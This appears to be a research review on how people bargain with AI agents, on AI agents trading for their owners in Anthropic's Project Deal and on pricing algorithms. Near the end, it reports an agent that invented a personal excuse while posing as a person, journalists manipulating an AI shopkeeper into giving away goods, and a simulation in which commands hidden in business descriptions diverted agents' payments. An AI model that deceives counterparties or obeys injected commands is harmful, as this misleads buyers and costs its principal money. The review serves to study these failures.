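The borrowers in the debt study owed money to a finance company, but when an AI sells a used car for its owner, any discount the buyer negotiates leaves a particular person with less money. Some buyers may go easier on the agent as a result. Most laboratory games cannot show whether people do this, because the experimenters never told players what would happen to the machine's earnings. In experiments that did tell them, players who were simply giving money away were far more generous if a person would receive it. The effect is less consistent in bargaining and seems to depend on whether people are making an offer or answering one.

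### An unnamed institution

In the main experiments on algorithm exploitation by Karpus and colleagues, players knew that their own points would be converted to money. Nobody told them where the AI's earnings would go, so a player who took everything could assume that no one had lost anything.

Karpus and colleagues changed the description of the AI in experiments 5 to 8, in which 422 people played the trust game and 214 played Chicken, all against an AI. Half read that the "AI's earnings will go to the institution which the AI represents", and the other half read a shorter description that left out how the AI reasoned. In the trust game, players kept exploiting the AI under both descriptions. In Chicken, more people cooperated than before, and exploitation weakened somewhat.

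It is unclear how much of the change in Chicken was due to the institution, because other things had changed too. The earlier games took place in early 2019 and the new ones in 2020, during the pandemic. The new games included no pairs of human players for comparison. Karpus and colleagues attribute part of the rise to people having become more cautious and more willing to cooperate with anyone. More people also failed the comprehension test (51%, compared with 32% in the earlier games), so those who passed may have differed from the earlier players.

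The trust game result is easier to interpret. People still exploited the AI when its earnings went to an institution. But the institution was unnamed, so players had no particular person to picture. Karpus and colleagues list this as a limitation, writing that such a payment is "not the same as benefiting a particular third-party human".

There is weak evidence that people treat an AI better when a person receives what it earns. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, where a person received ChatGPT's earnings, second movers in the trust game treated the AI only slightly worse than they treated a person, whereas in Karpus and colleagues' main experiment they treated it much worse. But the two studies differed in too many other ways to show whether this was the reason.

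### Where the machine's money goes

In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) reviewed the instructions of 160 earlier studies and found that 132 gave players no information about the machine's earnings. They then had 899 Americans recruited online make decisions under one of six descriptions, five of which covered the ways earlier studies had dealt with the money.

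Each participant made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money with a partner, one of which was better for the participant. A third of the participants played a dictator game. The rest played a game in which the partner moved first and could either decide the outcome or leave the choice to them. One round, drawn at random, counted for payment. When a machine had to move, it imitated human players' earlier moves. The last column of the table shows how often participants picked the option that was worse for themselves.

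| Partner, and what players learned about its earnings | Earlier studies that did this | Chose to share |
|---|---|---|
| A person, who keeps them | – | 29.9% |
| A machine; another participant gets them | 7 | 24.3% |
| A machine; its programmer gets them | 2 | 23.5% |
| A machine; no information | 132 | 14.5% |
| A machine, which keeps them | 14 | 13.4% |
| A machine; nobody gets them | 5 | 9.4% |

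Telling players that a person would receive the machine's earnings closed about three-fifths of the gap between a human partner and a machine whose earnings they knew nothing about. It made no clear difference whether that person was the programmer or a stranger who had done nothing to earn the money. The percentages are safer to rely on than the effect sizes von Schenk and colleagues report with them, which are tiny (below 0.1) for a gap of 6 points but very large (above 1) for a gap of 16 points.

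To find out what lay behind these choices, von Schenk and colleagues fitted a model in which a player cares about a weighted average of the two payoffs:

U = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × partner's payoff

The weight *w* can depend on whether the player is ahead of or behind her partner, and on whether the partner has just treated her kindly or unkindly. For players who were ahead of a human partner, the estimated weight was 0.35. If such a player pays £*x* to raise her partner's payoff by £1, she gains 0.35 from the partner's extra pound and loses 0.65*x*, so she would pay up to 0.35/0.65, or about £0.54. Von Schenk and colleagues report £0.53, presumably from the unrounded weight.

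When the machine represented a person, the weight was about 0.25, and players would give up roughly £0.31. The weight was close to zero when the machine represented nobody or when players had no information.

By contrast, players who were behind their partner had a weight of −0.07 for a human partner, which means they would have paid about 6p to take £1 away from that partner, and a weight near zero for every kind of machine. A beneficiary therefore changed behaviour only among people who were already ahead. Outside the laboratory, someone about to hand over several thousand pounds for a used car may not feel ahead of the seller, and a borrower in arrears is unlikely to feel ahead of a finance company. If these weights applied to them, neither would give up much for the other side's benefit, whether they were dealing with a person or a machine.

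Kind treatment by a human partner added 0.13 to the weight and unkind treatment added 0.10, so the partner's conduct made very little difference. Both numbers fell to around zero for machines with no human beneficiary. Von Schenk and colleagues describe this as reciprocity disappearing, but it looks more like the loss of a general goodwill that people had extended to human partners regardless of how those partners treated them.

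When nobody receives a machine's earnings, sharing with it wastes money. Von Schenk and colleagues classed 55% of players in this condition as spiteful, compared with 11% of those who faced a person, but "spiteful" hardly describes people who kept money that would otherwise have gone to no one. Part of the machine penalty in older studies may likewise be a sensible response to a partner that has no use for money. The rest is harder to explain this way, because even when people knew that a person would be paid, they still shared about a fifth less often through a machine than directly with a person.

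### Believing that nobody loses

After the game, Von Schenk and colleagues used an open text box to ask players what they had assumed happened to the machine's earnings when nobody told them. The most common answer, from 41.9%, was that the earnings were not paid out at all. Only 3.8% thought the experimenter kept them.

The researchers then showed the same instructions to 150 people who did not play and had nothing to gain from any particular answer. Of them, 18.2% thought the money went unpaid and 21.4% thought the experimenter kept it. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that the players' beliefs were self-serving. Players could feel less guilty about keeping the money if they believed it would otherwise have gone to nobody.

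The difference is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but players gave their answers after making all 30 choices. Some may have kept the money first and adopted the belief afterwards as an excuse. In that case, the belief did not cause the behaviour, and correcting it might not change much. Asking half of the players before they chose would help to test this. The table offers some indirect evidence that the belief matters, since people who had no information behaved almost exactly like those who knew that the machine kept its earnings. Telling players that the machine represented a person raised sharing by 9 or 10 percentage points.

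### Three players and twelve points

An agent haggling with a buyer can refuse her offer or sell to somebody else, so she cannot impose a split as the dictator in a dictator game can. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, studied a game with both features. Their final sample contained 2,234 Americans, who played in groups of three to divide 12 points. Players moved around a grid on which each cell stood for one division of the points. Once two players had stayed on the same cell for ten seconds, the deal was final, and a player who had not joined got nothing. Each point was worth 25.5p at the start of a round and fell steadily to zero over two minutes. Groups stayed together for ten rounds.

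The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was a person, and players did not know their own labels. Any difference in earnings therefore came from how others responded to the label. In groups with both labels, players labelled "AI" earned 72.5p a round, about 18% less than the 87.9p earned by players labelled "human".

Godazgar and colleagues attribute 29% of this gap to "AI" players being left out of deals more often and 71% to worse terms within the deals. "AI" players were part of the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for "human" players. Players with one opponent of each kind made lower opening offers to the "AI" one. Even when all three players accepted the same division, the "AI" players received about 12p less. Checking only whether AI agents are included in deals would therefore miss most of what their principals lose. In an earlier experiment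 with the same kind of game, by contrast, women earned less than men mainly because others left them out.

Half of the groups read that some players might be AI agents trained on human play. The other half read that some players might have delegated their decisions to such an agent. If people treat an AI better when it acts for somebody, the gap should have been smaller in the groups that read about delegation. It was 14.8p in those groups and 16.0p in the others.

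So small a difference may well be due to chance, but the description could still have had an effect. Godazgar and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat an effect smaller than 0.2 standard deviations, or 7.1p a round, as negligible. The 90% confidence interval ran from a 7.2p reduction in the gap to a 5.7p increase, so the equivalence test narrowly failed (p = 0.051). It would have passed easily with a bound based on the standard deviation of single rounds. Either way, the data are compatible with delegation having no effect and with it removing about 7p, which is nearly half of the gap.

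Players may also have paid little attention to the description. The researchers checked that players remembered which opponents carried the AI label and excluded those who did not, but they report no similar check that players remembered the AI was acting for someone. The label stayed on the screen throughout, while the delegation was mentioned in one line of the instructions, which said only that some players *might* have delegated.

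Other work suggests that people hold a delegate to different standards even when they notice whom it represents. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, studied what people consider appropriate in two economic games, including an ultimatum game over $10. Godazgar and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people may judge a model's offers less appropriate even if the model is acting for a person.

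### Making an offer and answering one

Two further experiments studied two-player bargaining with an AI that had a human beneficiary. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found that people playing an ultimatum game generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but were more willing to forgo higher payoffs when the algorithm's earnings benefited a human.

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people in Osaka bargain over 100 points with either another participant or GPT-5.4. Player 1 makes an offer, which player 2 can refuse and counter. If player 1 refuses the counter-offer, player 1 makes a final offer. Each further stage multiplies player 1's points by 0.6 and player 2's by 0.4.

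Two players who cared only about their own points, and knew this about each other, would settle at once on 16 points for player 2. If bargaining reached the last stage, player 1 could offer almost nothing and keep about 100 points, which would be worth 36 by then. At the second stage, player 2 would therefore have to offer her 60 points, also worth 36 by then, and keep 40 for himself, worth 16. So player 1 would open by offering 16, the least that player 2 would accept.

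People offered far more than that, averaging 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to an AI whose earnings affected nobody's pay. A third group offered an average of 38.3 to an AI whose earnings could become another participant's pay, so having a human beneficiary made practically no difference to the average offer.

People did respond differently to the AI's offers when a person might benefit from its earnings. The AI nearly always opened by offering 40 points. Player 2 can never earn more by refusing 40, because even all 100 points in the second stage would be worth only 40, so a refusal is either a mistake or a punishment. People accepted 86.0% of the AI's unfair opening offers (those below 50) when it earned for nobody, and 97.6% when a person might benefit.

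This amounts to 18 refusals in one group and 3 in the other, with only 26 people in each, so a few stubborn players could have produced much of the difference. The difference remains statistically significant when the analysis allows for repeated decisions by the same person, but by a smaller margin. Fu and colleagues also told players only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, to avoid hinting at what behaviour they expected. Players had to infer that the opposing AI's points might likewise go to somebody else. Most understood the rule, but many said that it had not strongly affected their decisions.

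People accepted only 85.3% of unfair opening offers from other people, although refusing those also cost the other person money. A simple concern for another human's earnings therefore cannot explain why they were more lenient with the AI. The difference might be blame, because refusing the AI's offer would have punished someone who had no say in it, rather than the person who made the offer. If this is right, the owner of the used car should not count on the same leniency. She instructs the agent as well as benefiting from the sale, so a buyer who thinks she told it to drive a hard bargain has good reason to punish her by walking away.

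### Why the results differ

The conflict is easier to see when each result is expressed as a shortfall compared with a human partner or player. The rows measure different things, so only differences within a row mean much.

| Outcome | AI with no person mentioned, or none paid | AI with a person behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Choices to share (von Schenk and colleagues) | 52% lower | 19 to 21% lower |
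| Earnings in three-player bargaining (Godazgar and colleagues) | 18% lower | 17% lower |
| Opening offers in two-player bargaining (Fu and colleagues) | 8% lower | 8% lower |

The experiments differ most in how people treat an AI that has no human beneficiary. In the sharing games, people took nearly everything they could from such an AI. In the bargaining games, they treated it only somewhat worse than a person, so adding a beneficiary could do little to improve its treatment.

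Bargaining itself could account for this. A dictator can give nothing and keep all the money, but a player whose opponent can refuse may end up with nothing if she offers nothing, so self-interest stops her from offering very little, whatever she thinks of machines. This would also explain why the beneficiary in Fu and colleagues' experiment affected answers but not offers, since someone answering an offer doesn't have to guess what the other side will accept. Fu and colleagues give a related explanation, that the advantage of moving first outweighed the proposers' concern for others.

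How the experimenters mentioned the person could matter just as much. Von Schenk and colleagues told players who would receive the money. The descriptions that Godazgar and colleagues report cover who makes the decisions, leaving players to infer who is paid. Because players readily assume that nobody is paid, some in the delegation groups may not have inferred that a person would be. There is weak evidence that others did. "Human" players offered "AI" opponents 0.93 points less than "human" ones when they had read about independent agents, and 0.68 points less when they had read about delegates. Godazgar and colleagues did not test whether these two gaps differ, and the difference almost disappears among "AI" players, who were also people.

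Partner choice probably matters too. With three players, someone who dislikes dealing with an AI can turn to the other person. Concern for a stranger's pay does little for an agent that people would rather avoid. Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022) let the 480 participants in *For What It's Worth* choose between bargaining with a person, a person with an AI adviser, and an autonomous AI. According to Fu and colleagues' summary, many of those answering offers preferred a human opponent even when this cost them money. But partner choice doesn't easily explain the lower offers to AI in Fu and colleagues' experiment, where players could not choose their opponents.

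Repetition is the least convincing of these explanations. The gap in Godazgar and colleagues' game showed no clear trend over the ten rounds. Mutzner and colleagues' public goods game also lasted ten rounds, but the label had no detectable effect. Ten rounds with the same partners evidently do not produce a penalty unless players can see whom they are favouring.

An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the three-player game and varying only what participants read. Some groups would read that another participant receives the AI's points, some that nobody does, and some nothing about who receives them. The researchers would test each version with both the "agent" and the "delegate" descriptions. If the vague wording caused the gap, stating that a person receives the points should shrink it. If bargaining itself limits how badly people treat a machine, even groups who know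 that nobody receives the points should offer the AI nearly as much as before.

In some groups, all three players would also have to agree, so the AI could not be left out, and some groups would play a single round. A dictator game with the same instructions would show whether the wording has any effect when recipients have no say in the split.

The experiment would have to be large. Godazgar and colleagues' confidence interval implies a standard error of about 3.9p for the effect of the description. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a statement that removed a third of the gap, or about 5p, researchers would need a standard error near 1.8p. That would require roughly 8,000 players in mixed groups for each pair of descriptions they compared. They would need about 2,500 if the statement removed three-fifths of the gap, in proportion to the effect von Schenk and colleagues found.

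### The person who sends the agent

All of these experiments are about the counterpart, but an agent may also change how its principal behaves. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, found that people programmed self-driving vehicles to be more cooperative than they were when driving themselves. The computerised experiments involved 1,225 volunteers, according to a press release from the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). De Melo and colleagues attribute the result to timing, because someone who sets a rule in advance is not facing an immediate selfish reward.

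In the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, Gratch explains that the result was the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Earlier research on human intermediaries had led them to think that people would be more selfish when acting through a representative.

If the finding extends to selling a car, the owner might give her agent gentler instructions in advance than she would follow herself when facing the buyer. Her agent would then concede more than she would have, and the buyer, knowing it to be an AI, might offer it less than he would have offered her. However, a rule for sharing the road is very different from an instruction to get a good price, and in other experiments delegating to an AI has made people more dishonest. These results also assume that the other side is a person, but the buyer may soon use an agent too.

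People do not seem to expect any such cost from delegating to an AI. Over ten rounds, the players in Godazgar and colleagues' experiment showed by their own play that delegating could cost the person who does it. Asked afterward how willing they would be to delegate future negotiations to an AI, they still averaged 4.1 on a six-point scale.

### What a real counterpart can know

No field experiment seems to have varied what people know about who gains from an AI's earnings. In the field studies of loan sales, freight dispatching and debt collection, the AI worked for a company, but none compared people who had thought about the company's gain with people who had not. All the evidence for a beneficiary effect comes from games in which the experimenter guaranteed the payment.

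In the games, replacing a human player with a machine usually changes both who makes the decisions and whether a person keeps the earnings. Many companies that replace an employee with an AI change only who makes the decisions. When a lender replaces a debt collector with an AI, for example, the repayment goes to the lender either way. The part of the machine penalty that comes from believing that nobody earns the money should then largely disappear, unless customers think the human collector is on commission. The remaining penalty is closer to the drop from 30% to 24% in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment than to the drop from 30% to 14%.

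Even that comparison is imperfect, because none of the study's six groups dealt with a person earning money for someone else, as most sales staff and debt collectors do. Adding such a group would be cheap, and it would show how much of the remaining drop comes from the go-between being a machine and how much from having any go-between.

If the owner of a car sells it privately through an AI agent instead of haggling in person, the money still goes to her, but the buyer no longer sees her. He may know that someone owns the car and still find it easy to believe that a low offer hurts nobody, perhaps because he assumes the owner has set a minimum she is happy with. Nobody has tested whether buyers think this way.

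Commercial AI systems have differed in what they tell users about who earns money from them. In 2023, Von Schenk and colleagues asked two chatbots whether to buy their premium versions. Replika, a companion app, encouraged the purchase and indicated that it would itself benefit. ChatGPT avoided a recommendation and replied that it would not personally benefit, without mentioning that OpenAI would earn the money. Replika's answer matches the experimental condition in which people were told that the machine keeps its earnings, and ChatGPT's is close to the condition in which they were given no information. People shared about equally rarely in those two conditions. The European duty to disclose that a customer is talking to an AI does not require disclosing who profits from the conversation.

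Bargaining agents are already in use where the beneficiary should be easier to identify. Fu and colleagues mention Walmart's chatbots, which negotiate prices and terms with suppliers, a haggling bot at the clothing retailer ASOS, and an agent that bargains for sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. A Walmart supplier presumably knows that Walmart gains from a lower price and is unlikely to feel sorry for it. The Xianyu sellers are more like the owner of the used car. A marketplace like Xianyu could run the missing field experiment by randomly adding a line to the agent's first message saying that the money goes to the seller, then comparing the final prices and the share of sales that fall through.

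Such a line would be easy to abuse if it worked. Players in a laboratory can usually trust the experimenter's account of who gets paid, but a buyer has only the seller's word, and a car dealer would benefit from having its agent mention a made-up student who needs the money for rent. Companies can also win cooperation without mentioning a beneficiary. Research Outreach's *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (2020) describes work by de Melo and Kazunori Terada in which simple cues, such as a virtual face that shows emotion, reduced people's bias against machine partners. A smiling face costs a company nothing to add and gives the buyer no information about whose money is at stake.

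## A marketplace where AI agents traded for their owners

If the buyer of the used car also has an agent, the two agents haggle with each other. How generous people are towards an AI then matters less than how well each agent serves its owner, and at whose expense. Results from an economic game and a market for second-hand goods seem to conflict on this. In the game, an AI that bargained for one player appeared to help the others too, whereas in the market, people with better agents gained money at the expense of people with worse ones.

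### A game with an optional delegate

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips online in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and players knew only their own values. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the computer picked one at random to make the trade. After nine turns, players kept whatever value they had added to their starting chips.

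Each group played three games in random order, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash helping in a different role in each. As adviser, it suggested a move, which the player could edit. As coach, it commented on a move the player had drafted. As delegate, it made the move, and the player could not change it. Players chose on every turn whether to use the help, and could not see whether others had used it.

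| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who used it for at least one proposal | 72% | 62% | 65% |
| Proposals made with it | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Group's gains, compared with groups without AI (percentage points of the maximum) | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, proposed with AI | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
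| Joint gain per accepted trade, proposed without AI | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

Groups with access to a delegate achieved about 62% of the greatest possible gain, compared with about 54% for groups without AI. The difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033) but not after correcting for three comparisons (p = 0.10). The groups without AI also came from an earlier study, so access to AI was not randomly assigned.

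More surprisingly, players who could have used the delegate but never did so for a proposal earned 21.6% more than players in the groups without AI, and slightly more than the players who did use it. Zhu, Thain and colleagues suggest that the delegate acts as a "market maker", whose better offers benefit everyone. But the result is not quite statistically significant even before correction (p = 0.054), and they warn that the players who chose not to use the delegate may already have been better bargainers.

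The adviser games are another reason to doubt that good offers from an AI raise everybody's earnings. In those games, players completed 158 trades with the AI's help, compared with 160 in the delegate games, and those 158 trades were nearly as valuable. If good offers did raise everybody's earnings, players who ignored the adviser should have gained too, but they earned slightly less than players without AI.

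These figures also count against Zhu, Thain and colleagues' explanation for the delegate's success, which is that people spoil an adviser's suggestions by toning them down. Players did change about 29% of the proposals they requested from the adviser, more often making the trade smaller than larger. But most of the difference between adviser and delegate games came from trades that players proposed without any AI.

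The game shows no sign that delegates enriched their users at other players' expense. This might not hold if players knew about the delegates, since people offer worse terms to players labelled as AI.

### Sixty-nine colleagues and their belongings

In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let AI agents trade real possessions among its staff. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 employees in San Francisco volunteered for a week-long market. Claude first interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers became the agent's instructions. Each participant had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what the agent had bought and sold.

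The agents then traded in a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system. Software called on them in random order, and on its turn an agent could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. No human intervened once trading began, even to approve a price.

Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In runs B and C, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only the deals in run A were real. Participants learned this, and how the runs differed, only after filling in a survey about all four.

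In run A, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The owners then met and exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. In response to a survey question, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

### The same item, sold by a better model

Runs B and C assigned participants to Opus or Haiku at random, which prevents the bias that could arise if, for example, people with worse things to sell had chosen Haiku. Each person's goods and instructions were also the same in both runs, so Anthropic could compare the results of people who had Opus in one run and Haiku in the other. It estimated that people completed about two more deals with Opus (p = 0.001), a large difference given that the average participant took part in between five and six deals.

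Prices are harder to compare, because an agent selling a ruby will get more than one selling a plush toy. Anthropic therefore compared items that sold more than once. In runs B and C, 44 items sold both times with a different model acting for the seller, and Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. For example, a broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

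A second estimate used all 782 deals from the four runs, including 161 items that sold at least twice, and separated the effect of the seller's model from that of the buyer's. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller (p = 0.030) and paid $2.45 less as a buyer (p = 0.015). Runs A and D had no Haiku agents, but their prices helped establish what each item usually sold for.

The average price was $20.05, so the better model was worth about 13% of the price to a seller and 12% to a buyer. For someone with an average number of sales and purchases, that comes to roughly $14 over the week.

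Models were assigned at random, but agents chose which deals to make. Anthropic acknowledges that the estimates could be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. Owners would still benefit, but part of the advantage would come from searching rather than bargaining. A raw price comparison is even less reliable. Opus sold to Haiku for an average of $24.18 and to Opus for $18.63. That gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, so much of it may reflect differences in what was sold.

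Other companies' models show a similar pattern in simulation. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models haggle over electronics, vehicles and property, using real list prices. They then compared mismatched pairs with a pair in which both sides used a strong model, DeepSeek-R1. Weak models selling to DeepSeek-R1 got 9.5% less on average, and weak models buying from it paid about 2% more. (The 9.5% is a fall in the sale price, so the sellers' profits must have fallen by more.)

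The buyer's model may have mattered less than in Project Deal because a weak buyer had little to lose. Even DeepSeek-R1 got only about 6% off the list price when it bought from itself. A weak buyer who got no discount would have paid only about 6% more, whereas a weak seller could be talked down much further.

### Could people tell?

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage, and warns that in real markets, people with worse agents might lose out without realising it.

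The fairness ratings alone are weaker evidence than they seem. Anthropic describes the ends of the scale as unfair to one party and unfair to the other. If those parties were the seller and the buyer, a Haiku user who felt cheated in both roles would have rated some deals low and others high, and the average could still be close to 4.

Two other questions avoid this problem. Satisfaction with deals was 0.22 points higher for Opus on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.378). Participants also ranked the four runs by what they would have ended up with. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus run and 11 their Haiku run. With so few people, the result would have been significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference.

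The 11 were not necessarily mistaken. Someone may prefer the run in which her agent found the books she wanted, even if it paid $3 more for them. Project Deal shows that a disadvantage of around 12% of the price did not produce clear dissatisfaction.

The disadvantage is probably harder to see outside an experiment. Participants in Project Deal saw all four outcomes side by side before ranking them. Normally, the owner of the folding bike would have learned only that it sold for $38, not that another agent could have got $65. The chip traders' preferences did not follow their earnings either. More than twice as many wanted the adviser as wanted the delegate, although only the delegate showed much sign of raising gains. Nobody had told them how well the AI played.

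### Asking an agent to drive a hard bargain

Some participants in Project Deal told Claude to start with very low offers. Others asked it to be nice, because the people on the other side were colleagues. Afterwards, Claude read the interviews and classified participants by whether they had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Their agents were not significantly more likely to sell an item. The items they sold went for about $6 more, but these sellers had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking price, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, but this difference was not significant either.

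The data on buyers cannot support Anthropic's inference that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions. A p-value of 0.778 on a difference of 56 cents implies a margin of error of nearly $4 in either direction, so telling agents to bargain hard might have saved buyers $3 an item, more than Opus saved them. Participants also chose their own instructions, so those who wanted a tough agent may have differed from the rest in other ways.

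The follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), is more convincing on this point. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and Claude agents traded the books on their behalf. Anthropic then re-ran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model made more difference than the instructions to how well agents negotiated.

Other evidence suggests that principals do influence what their agents achieve. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that results depended on people's prompting strategies and demographic characteristics, which Anthropic says is somewhat in tension with Project Deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites their work as showing that outcomes still vary substantially between principals after they delegate.

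Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as an instruction. Telling an agent to be tough is different from giving it a number, such as a budget, which can matter a good deal. In Zhu, Sun and colleagues' simulation, all the buyers' agents were told to get the lowest possible price, but those with larger budgets got discounts up to nearly nine percentage points smaller. Some agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the list price. An owner who gives her agent a generous limit may lose more than she would gain by telling it to haggle.

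An agent can also negotiate well but misjudge what its owner wants. In Project Deal, one participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. In Project Swap, participants ranked ten books, and after a five-minute chat their agents put a pair of books in the same order as their owners 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for so short a conversation, and attributes most of Project Swap's shortcomings to what the agents did not know about their owners.

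### Shared gains and shifted money

The results of the chip game and Project Deal seem to conflict on whether an agent's gains come at someone else's expense because the two studies measured different things. The game's researchers set the value of every chip, so they could add up what all three players gained. In Project Deal, nobody knows what the folding bike was worth to its buyer, so the study could only compare prices, and any increase in price costs the buyer as much as it earns the seller.

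Another difference is that the game compared having an AI with having none, while the market compared a strong AI with a weak one. Both results could hold in the same setting. Agents may arrange sales that their owners would never have got round to, and the stronger agent may then get its owner a larger share of the benefit.

If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the two price effects nearly cancel out, so the seller gets only $2.68 − $2.45, or 23 cents, more. Suppose the better model costs an extra $1 per deal. Each side gains by upgrading, whatever the other does, but if both upgrade, each ends up about a dollar worse off. This is a prisoner's dilemma between the owners, even if their agents are polite to each other.

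The extra deals that Opus users made could change this calculation if those deals were new, but they may have been deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made. Run A, which was all Opus, had 186 deals, and the other three runs averaged about 199, so there is no obvious sign that agents make more deals when all of them are strong. This is weak evidence, because one of those three runs was also all Opus.

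### How close Project Deal came to the field

The goods were real, the owners wanted to sell them, and people kept the deals their agents had made. This was closer to ordinary commerce than any of the laboratory games with an AI in the earlier sections. The comparison of models comes from two runs whose deals nobody honoured, but this is a smaller flaw than it seems because participants gave one interview for all four runs without knowing which would count. Players in a game may likewise not know which round the experimenter will pay for.

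The choice of traders is a bigger problem. They were volunteers from one AI company, trading with colleagues they would meet at the handover, and half of the items sold for $12 or less. A stranger selling a car has more to gain from hiding a fault and less reason to care what the buyer thinks of her. Every agent was a Claude model, so the experiment cannot show how agents from rival companies would deal with one another. Anthropic, which sells both models, also designed the comparison and analysed the results.

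Project Deal also had no run in which people traded for themselves, so it cannot show whether agents got better terms than their owners would have, and it provides little evidence about the machine penalty.

The market had no adversaries either, partly because participants could not talk to each other's agents. In Project Vend, where Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office, employees could talk to the agent and immediately tried to get it to misbehave. Claude refused their orders for sensitive items, but it also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that cost $15 online. In another trial, in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, journalists persuaded an AI shopkeeper to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

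This looks like algorithm exploitation with real goods. But journalists and AI company staff testing an agent for a story or for fun are not ordinary customers, and neither shop had a human shopkeeper for comparison. The two trials show what an agent may have to withstand, but not how often ordinary customers would try the same thing.

### Larger markets with invented customers

Simulations can include many more agents, and can include dishonest ones without harming anyone. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a market with agents for up to 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses, described in *Magentic Marketplace*. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The purchase was worth something to her only if it met every requirement, and her gain was then that value minus the price.

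When the software gave agents the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the greatest possible total gain for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Lengthening the list of results from three to 100 reduced customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60 to 100% of the time depending on the model. They almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues conclude that businesses would gain more from replying quickly than from improving what they sell. Their test of search-result order used three identical businesses. If the offers in the first-offer test were identical too, taking the first one left the customer no worse off, and the result does not show that agents would pass over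 a better, later offer. Such an advantage for speed could not have appeared in Project Deal, because the software called on agents in random order.

Some businesses in the simulation cheated by claiming awards they had not won, spreading rumours of food poisoning at competitors, or hiding commands to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but with several weaker models the hidden commands often diverted every payment to the cheating business. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may resist better. Still, the result suggests that a weak agent can cost its owner more than the couple of dollars an item lost among honest colleagues in Project Deal, because a dishonest seller could take the whole payment.

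A simulation with no people in it does not by itself show whether markets of agents resemble markets of people. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) tested this by having agents play a laboratory game that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter had run with people in 2011. The agents generally took part more often than people had, but their trade was concentrated on far fewer sellers. Findings about competition between human sellers may therefore not hold for agents, even when the rules are almost the same.

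For someone buying a used car, price may matter less than whether the other agent is telling the truth. In Project Deal, two agents were arranging for one participant to spend a day with another's dog when one agent apologised for a late reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects the agent was playing the part of a person online. The invented move did no harm, but an agent selling a car could harm the buyer by inventing a brake service.

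*BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a second-hand market to study this kind of failure. It compares what agents claim and do with records of who owns each item, what condition it is in and what the agents have already promised. Some tests give the agents a deadline or adversarial instructions. If one person sold a car to another through their agents, they would have no such record of its condition unless one of them paid a mechanic to inspect it.

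## Pricing algorithms and the buyers who pay more

Unlike a buyer who haggles or sends an agent to haggle, a driver filling up at a petrol station has no say in the price. If the two nearest stations both set their prices with software, the price depends largely on how the two programs respond to each other. In simulations, such programs learn to keep prices high, and petrol margins in Germany rose in places where competing stations seem to have adopted pricing software. It is less certain that margins rose because the programs had learned to keep prices high.

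### Cooperation at the drivers' expense

Suppose two fuel stations sell 1,000 litres a day between them, and each can charge either 12 or 7 cents a litre above its costs. Drivers all go to the cheaper station, or split evenly if the prices are the same.

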